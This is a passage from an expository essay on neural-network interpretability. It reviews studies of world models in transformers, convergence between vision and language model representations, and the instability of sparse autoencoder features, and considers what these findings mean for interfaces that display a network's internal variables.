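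The compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could decode the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but they could still decode the intersection in 99.8 per cent of cases. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network failed to represent the two routes as ending in the same place. But Vafa and colleagues were right that the network was unreliable, which matters more to someone following its directions than the quality of its internal map.

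In the real city, the current intersection screens off the legal turns from the route so far, but the intersection and destination don't screen off the network's next turn, because that also depends on the strength of the position signal and the amount of interference. An interface that showed only the decoded intersection would therefore look correct just before many of the errors. To warn its user, it would also have to show the strength of the position signal.

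### Planets without Newton

A network may use a variable for the task it learned but not for a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small new datasets and examining how they generalised. If a network has learned to organise its inputs by some state, then after this training it should tend to give the same answer to two histories in the same state.

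The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. But when they trained the network further to predict simple functions of these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

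They also trained it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law every time.

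Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the way the network received positions. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear map recovered the coordinates from the tokens' representations with an R² of only 0.86. The network might have stored positions in a nonlinear form, but such a representation is a poor starting point for calculating distances.

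Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network could see. When it could see only two, the force was almost perfectly decodable, with an R² of about 0.999. We can see why from the approximate equation of motion,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

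The only missing quantity is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In the second network, which could use 100 positions, the parameters of the elliptical orbit could be decoded with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. This network also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun of known mass, position and velocity determine the ellipse. The ellipse, the planet's position on it and its direction of travel also determine the velocity. Given either description, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one. An astronomer who wants to predict the rest of the orbit may prefer the ellipse, while an engineer who wants to know how a push would change the orbit needs the force law.

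The reply doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues used simpler data and measured what a linear probe could decode, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what the network relied on when it learned something new. Being able to decode force is encouraging, but the network may not use it in a new task. A network that fails Vafa and colleagues' test may still contain the right variable but generalise from another feature that fits the few new examples.

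### What next-token training rewards

Vafa and colleagues prove in the taxi study that a network that predicted the next token perfectly after every possible history would allow exactly the right continuations. But real training rewards predictions that are good on average over the histories in the data. In the small hidden Markov processes, the differences between beliefs come up constantly and affect predictions within a few tokens, so representing them improves the average prediction. Representing a difference that rarely affects the next token improves it much less.

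The 2025 study found this pattern in Othello networks trained further to reconstruct the board. They often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board still matched those on the real one. More generally, networks tended to treat two positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both. The taxi network does this to a small degree, with similar representations for intersections that have the same legal turns. This helps it somewhat, because a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. But a user who wants to know who is winning at Othello needs to distinguish between positions that have the same legal moves.

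Training a model to predict further ahead can change which histories it represents similarly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that next-token training draws together the representations of mainly histories that share the next token, while training on several future tokens also draws together those of histories that share a later one. On artificial street networks, they compared pairs of histories with different next tokens but the same token after that. Under next-token training, the average similarity of their representations was 0.055, no higher than for random pairs. Training on the next two tokens raised it to 0.264.

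But this kind of merging can go too far, because two states can share a later token without sharing a whole future. In a minimal example, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training on two steps strengthened a connection from A to D, which never appeared in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To correct this, they add a penalty that keeps the network's predicted future representations close to the ones it later computes. A designer who uses longer targets to get a more complete state should still check that the network separates places that allow different moves.

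## Do separately trained networks, and people, arrive at the same variables?

If separately trained networks learn the same variables, much of an interface for reading one network's state could carry over to another. If people use those variables too, the labels will need little explanation. The natural-abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks and people will share variables in this way, and researchers have tested the prediction about networks mainly by comparing their activations.

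### Measuring agreement between two networks

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the two networks' lists entry by entry, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order.

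One measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks share, averaged over all inputs. If k is 10 and three of a bus photograph's neighbours are the same in both networks, the photograph contributes 0.3. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead correlates the two networks' tables of distances between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares their tables of similarities and gives the most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most.

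None of these measures depends on the choice of axes. Suppose one network stores a tank's level and inflow as two numbers, u and v, while another stores (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. If the readings on two days are (3, 1) and (0, 5), the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5 in the first network and √(0.5 + 24.5) = 5 in the second. All other distances match too, so the two networks get a perfect score on every measure. But an operator could read the first network's numbers directly and would have to decode the second's. The networks represent the same space along different axes, and an interface has to show values along particular axes.

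### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more benchmark tasks arranged photographs more similarly to one another. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

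They also cited earlier evidence. Researchers connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, and the combined network still worked. Others found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same pattern in several vision models. These neurons are especially relevant to an interface because they suggest that networks sometimes share axes as well as a space.

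Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best such network gives observations a and b an inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) of

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and the first term is about 5.6 bits. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, any two images occur together as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network learn the same table of inner products. Even in this ideal case, the table determines only the distances between observations, so the two networks can still use different axes.

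Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse and that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed, as their argument predicts. Still, the highest agreement in their main comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

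Another kind of evidence comes from translating between representations without being told which items correspond. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Jha and colleagues that does this for embeddings using cycle consistency, which requires a translation into the other space and back to return to its starting point. A translator that turned every cat into a dog and back again would also meet this requirement, so the method can succeed only if the two spaces have similar enough shapes to guide the matching. Success is evidence of a shared space but not of shared axes, because the translator can rotate them. Jha and colleagues also worked with text embeddings, so both models had learned from the same kind of data.

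### What remains after correcting the scores

Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to real agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, when representations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, CKA shows some similarity even between unrelated representations. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by luck.

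Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which caption belongs to which image and repeating the entire search. They set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, then calculate

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

counting any negative result as zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the corresponding correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives a neighbour score of only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the networks are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

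*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts the links that both networks share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

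They then required the lengths of the shared links to match too, giving each link a weight of exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the global score fell to 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent of its original value, and the local score fell by similar amounts. A stricter requirement always lowers the score, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which suggests that they aren't converging on exact distances.

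Both corrections used the original 1,024 image-caption pairs. Koepke and colleagues point out that in such a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. With millions of alternatives, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph in a vision model may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model may describe the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the collection's size alone can't explain the fall.

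The score stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, to 1 per cent of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the earlier experiments measured agreement on broad categories. This may explain why You and colleagues' local and global scores were so closely related.

More detailed captions didn't close the gap. On a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at captions of 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA, which is more sensitive to fine distinctions. The trend with ability has also weakened: Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly continued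 on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

A designer could therefore expect a vision model and a language model to share a distinction such as vehicles versus animals, but not the finer distinctions within each category. Two language models are likely to share more, although a similarity score can't show which variables they share.

### Features that change with the random seed

The sparse autoencoders described earlier offer a way to look for the axes. Each converts a network's activations h into a much longer list of feature values z, and then rebuilds the activations as

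h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + b,

where each eᵢ is the direction belonging to one feature and b is a fixed offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

Sparsity can favour one set of axes over another. If most inputs contain only one of two concepts, each of those inputs needs one active feature when the concepts have separate axes, but two when the axes mix them. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) similarly contrasts methods that align whole representations, which allow changes such as rotations, with sparse methods, which assume that few of the underlying factors are present at once.

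Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this assumption is enough to fix the axes. They trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the average similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds it. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

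Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size. It was also lower for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest feature values than for an older kind that penalises the total activity.

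The features also change with the autoencoder's size. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder's set of features had been incomplete. Others could replace similar features already there. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the large one's feature directions, many of those features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder, so the large autoencoder's features are not all indivisible. They suggest choosing a size to suit the task if no better method is available.

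Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different networks and autoencoders, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions used to rebuild the layer's activations.

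The features that recurred, the stable ones, were also more important. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often for unstable features and phrases more often for stable ones.

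The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but as a group they occupied much the same directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe a plane, so many different sets of features can describe it equally well. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it explains all of them in real networks.

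A designer can use this result by training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders this way, and after brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as the original ones. For the features that don't recur, it may be safer to describe the group as a whole to the user than to name each direction.

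All these experiments kept the network fixed and changed only the tool for interpreting it. They show that the tool doesn't always find the same variables, but not that two networks use different ones. A researcher who finds little overlap between the features of two networks should first measure the overlap between repeated runs of the tool on one of them.

### The same answers from different methods

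Two networks can give identical outputs but compute them differently, as the earlier networks for adding three numbers did. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that trained networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations.

Two networks can produce the same output from different variables, which matters to anyone who wants to change one. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. One stores half the face and reflects it, while the other stores each half separately, which researchers call a fractured representation. Changing the variable for an eye would alter both eyes in the first drawing but only one in the second. A single control labelled "eyes" would therefore suit the first network but mislead users of the second.

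In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks use the same method without first describing it. They make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether each variant's representations are closer to those of its own original or of the other network. If the two networks use the same method, each variant should be closer to its own original about half the time, and the "congruity" score is near 1. If each variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0.

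They first tried the test on 600 networks built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known methods, and all were at least 96 per cent accurate. Four of the methods sorted the list, and the other two relied on counting. Networks that used the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between a sorting method and a counting method.

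Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, described earlier, of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies also found that the two families used different internal circuits. Both families learned from ordinary text and could do the task, so training on similar data doesn't guarantee a common method. A high score wouldn't establish common axes, though, because the test compares representations by how well a linear map converts one into the other. For the language models, the test also depended on earlier work to identify which parts could safely change.

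### Shared worlds and shared data

Even where networks agree, the cause may be similar data and training rather than the structure of the world. Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from photographs, captions and other text that people produced. People chose what to photograph and write about, and mostly chose things at the scale of everyday life. Two networks might both represent dogs because "dog" is a natural summary of many distant effects, or because people photograph dogs and write about them. The networks also have similar architectures and training methods. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often aim for human-like performance, which could push models towards human-like representations.

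*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, accepts that embeddings tend to align but rejects the claim that they align with an underlying reality. It objects that the probability distribution over events in Huh and colleagues' theory isn't itself a representation, so other representations can't converge on it. This is partly a dispute about wording, since networks could still converge on an accurate model of that distribution. But agreement between networks can't show that the model is accurate, because their training data could all omit the same thing.

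Comparisons between vision and language models partly avoid the problem, since a model trained only on images isn't trained on the text. But fine agreement was also weakest in these comparisons. In the planetary experiments described earlier, networks that learned about the same world in different ways did not arrive at the same variables. One represented force most clearly, and another the shape of the orbit.

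A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of the world from the effect of the data. Researchers could simulate a chemical plant whose full state they know and train two networks on it using different sensors, placed at random rather than where an engineer would put them. Each set of sensors would need to carry enough information about the plant's future, because otherwise the networks might disagree only because one set missed something. As a control, the researchers could train a second pair of networks on two unrelated plants with identical sensors. If the world determines the variables, the first pair should agree more than the second. Two networks trained on the same plant and sensors from different random seeds would show how much agreement to expect at best.

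The researchers would also have to vary the architecture and test individual variables as well as distances. To remove the bias towards human scale, one network could observe the molecules in a tank while another observed only gauges on the tank's walls. The natural-abstraction hypothesis would gain strong support if both came to use temperature. The translation theorem for natural latents doesn't guarantee this result, because it assumes that both models make the same predictions about the same observations.

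### Variables that people understand

The best-known evidence that networks and people agree concerns colour. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. They got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in images. They also cite studies in which networks matched people's judgements of how similar two images look. These results are about distances, so they support a shared space but don't show that a network has separate variables for qualities such as lightness, redness and blueness.

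Networks can also be compared with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if certain factors push networks towards an ideal representation that brains share, each factor should also make networks more similar to brains. The shared-data problem applies here too, because language models learn from text that people produced.

Most evidence about individual variables comes from automatic descriptions. A language model describes a feature, and researchers test how well the description predicts which passages activate it. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoder features scored 0.72 on average. One feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, even though its closest match in a second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. So a feature can be easy to describe even if some runs don't find it.

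An accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the network has learned anything, either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some of the features still received high description scores, but few of them recurred from one run to the next. Designers need to test both recurrence and description accuracy, because description scores alone would not have revealed this failure.

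A label can also fit every example so far and still be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature is active for horses and also for cows seen in poor light. It might represent horses and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and be right every time. Its activity is the same in both cases. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

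Researchers could test whether an interface's users understand a feature by showing them a few examples that activate it and asking them to predict its response to new ones, including difficult cases such as cows at dusk. If people predicted that a feature labeled "horse" would be inactive for the cows, but it was active, the label would be misleading, even if every network had the same feature.
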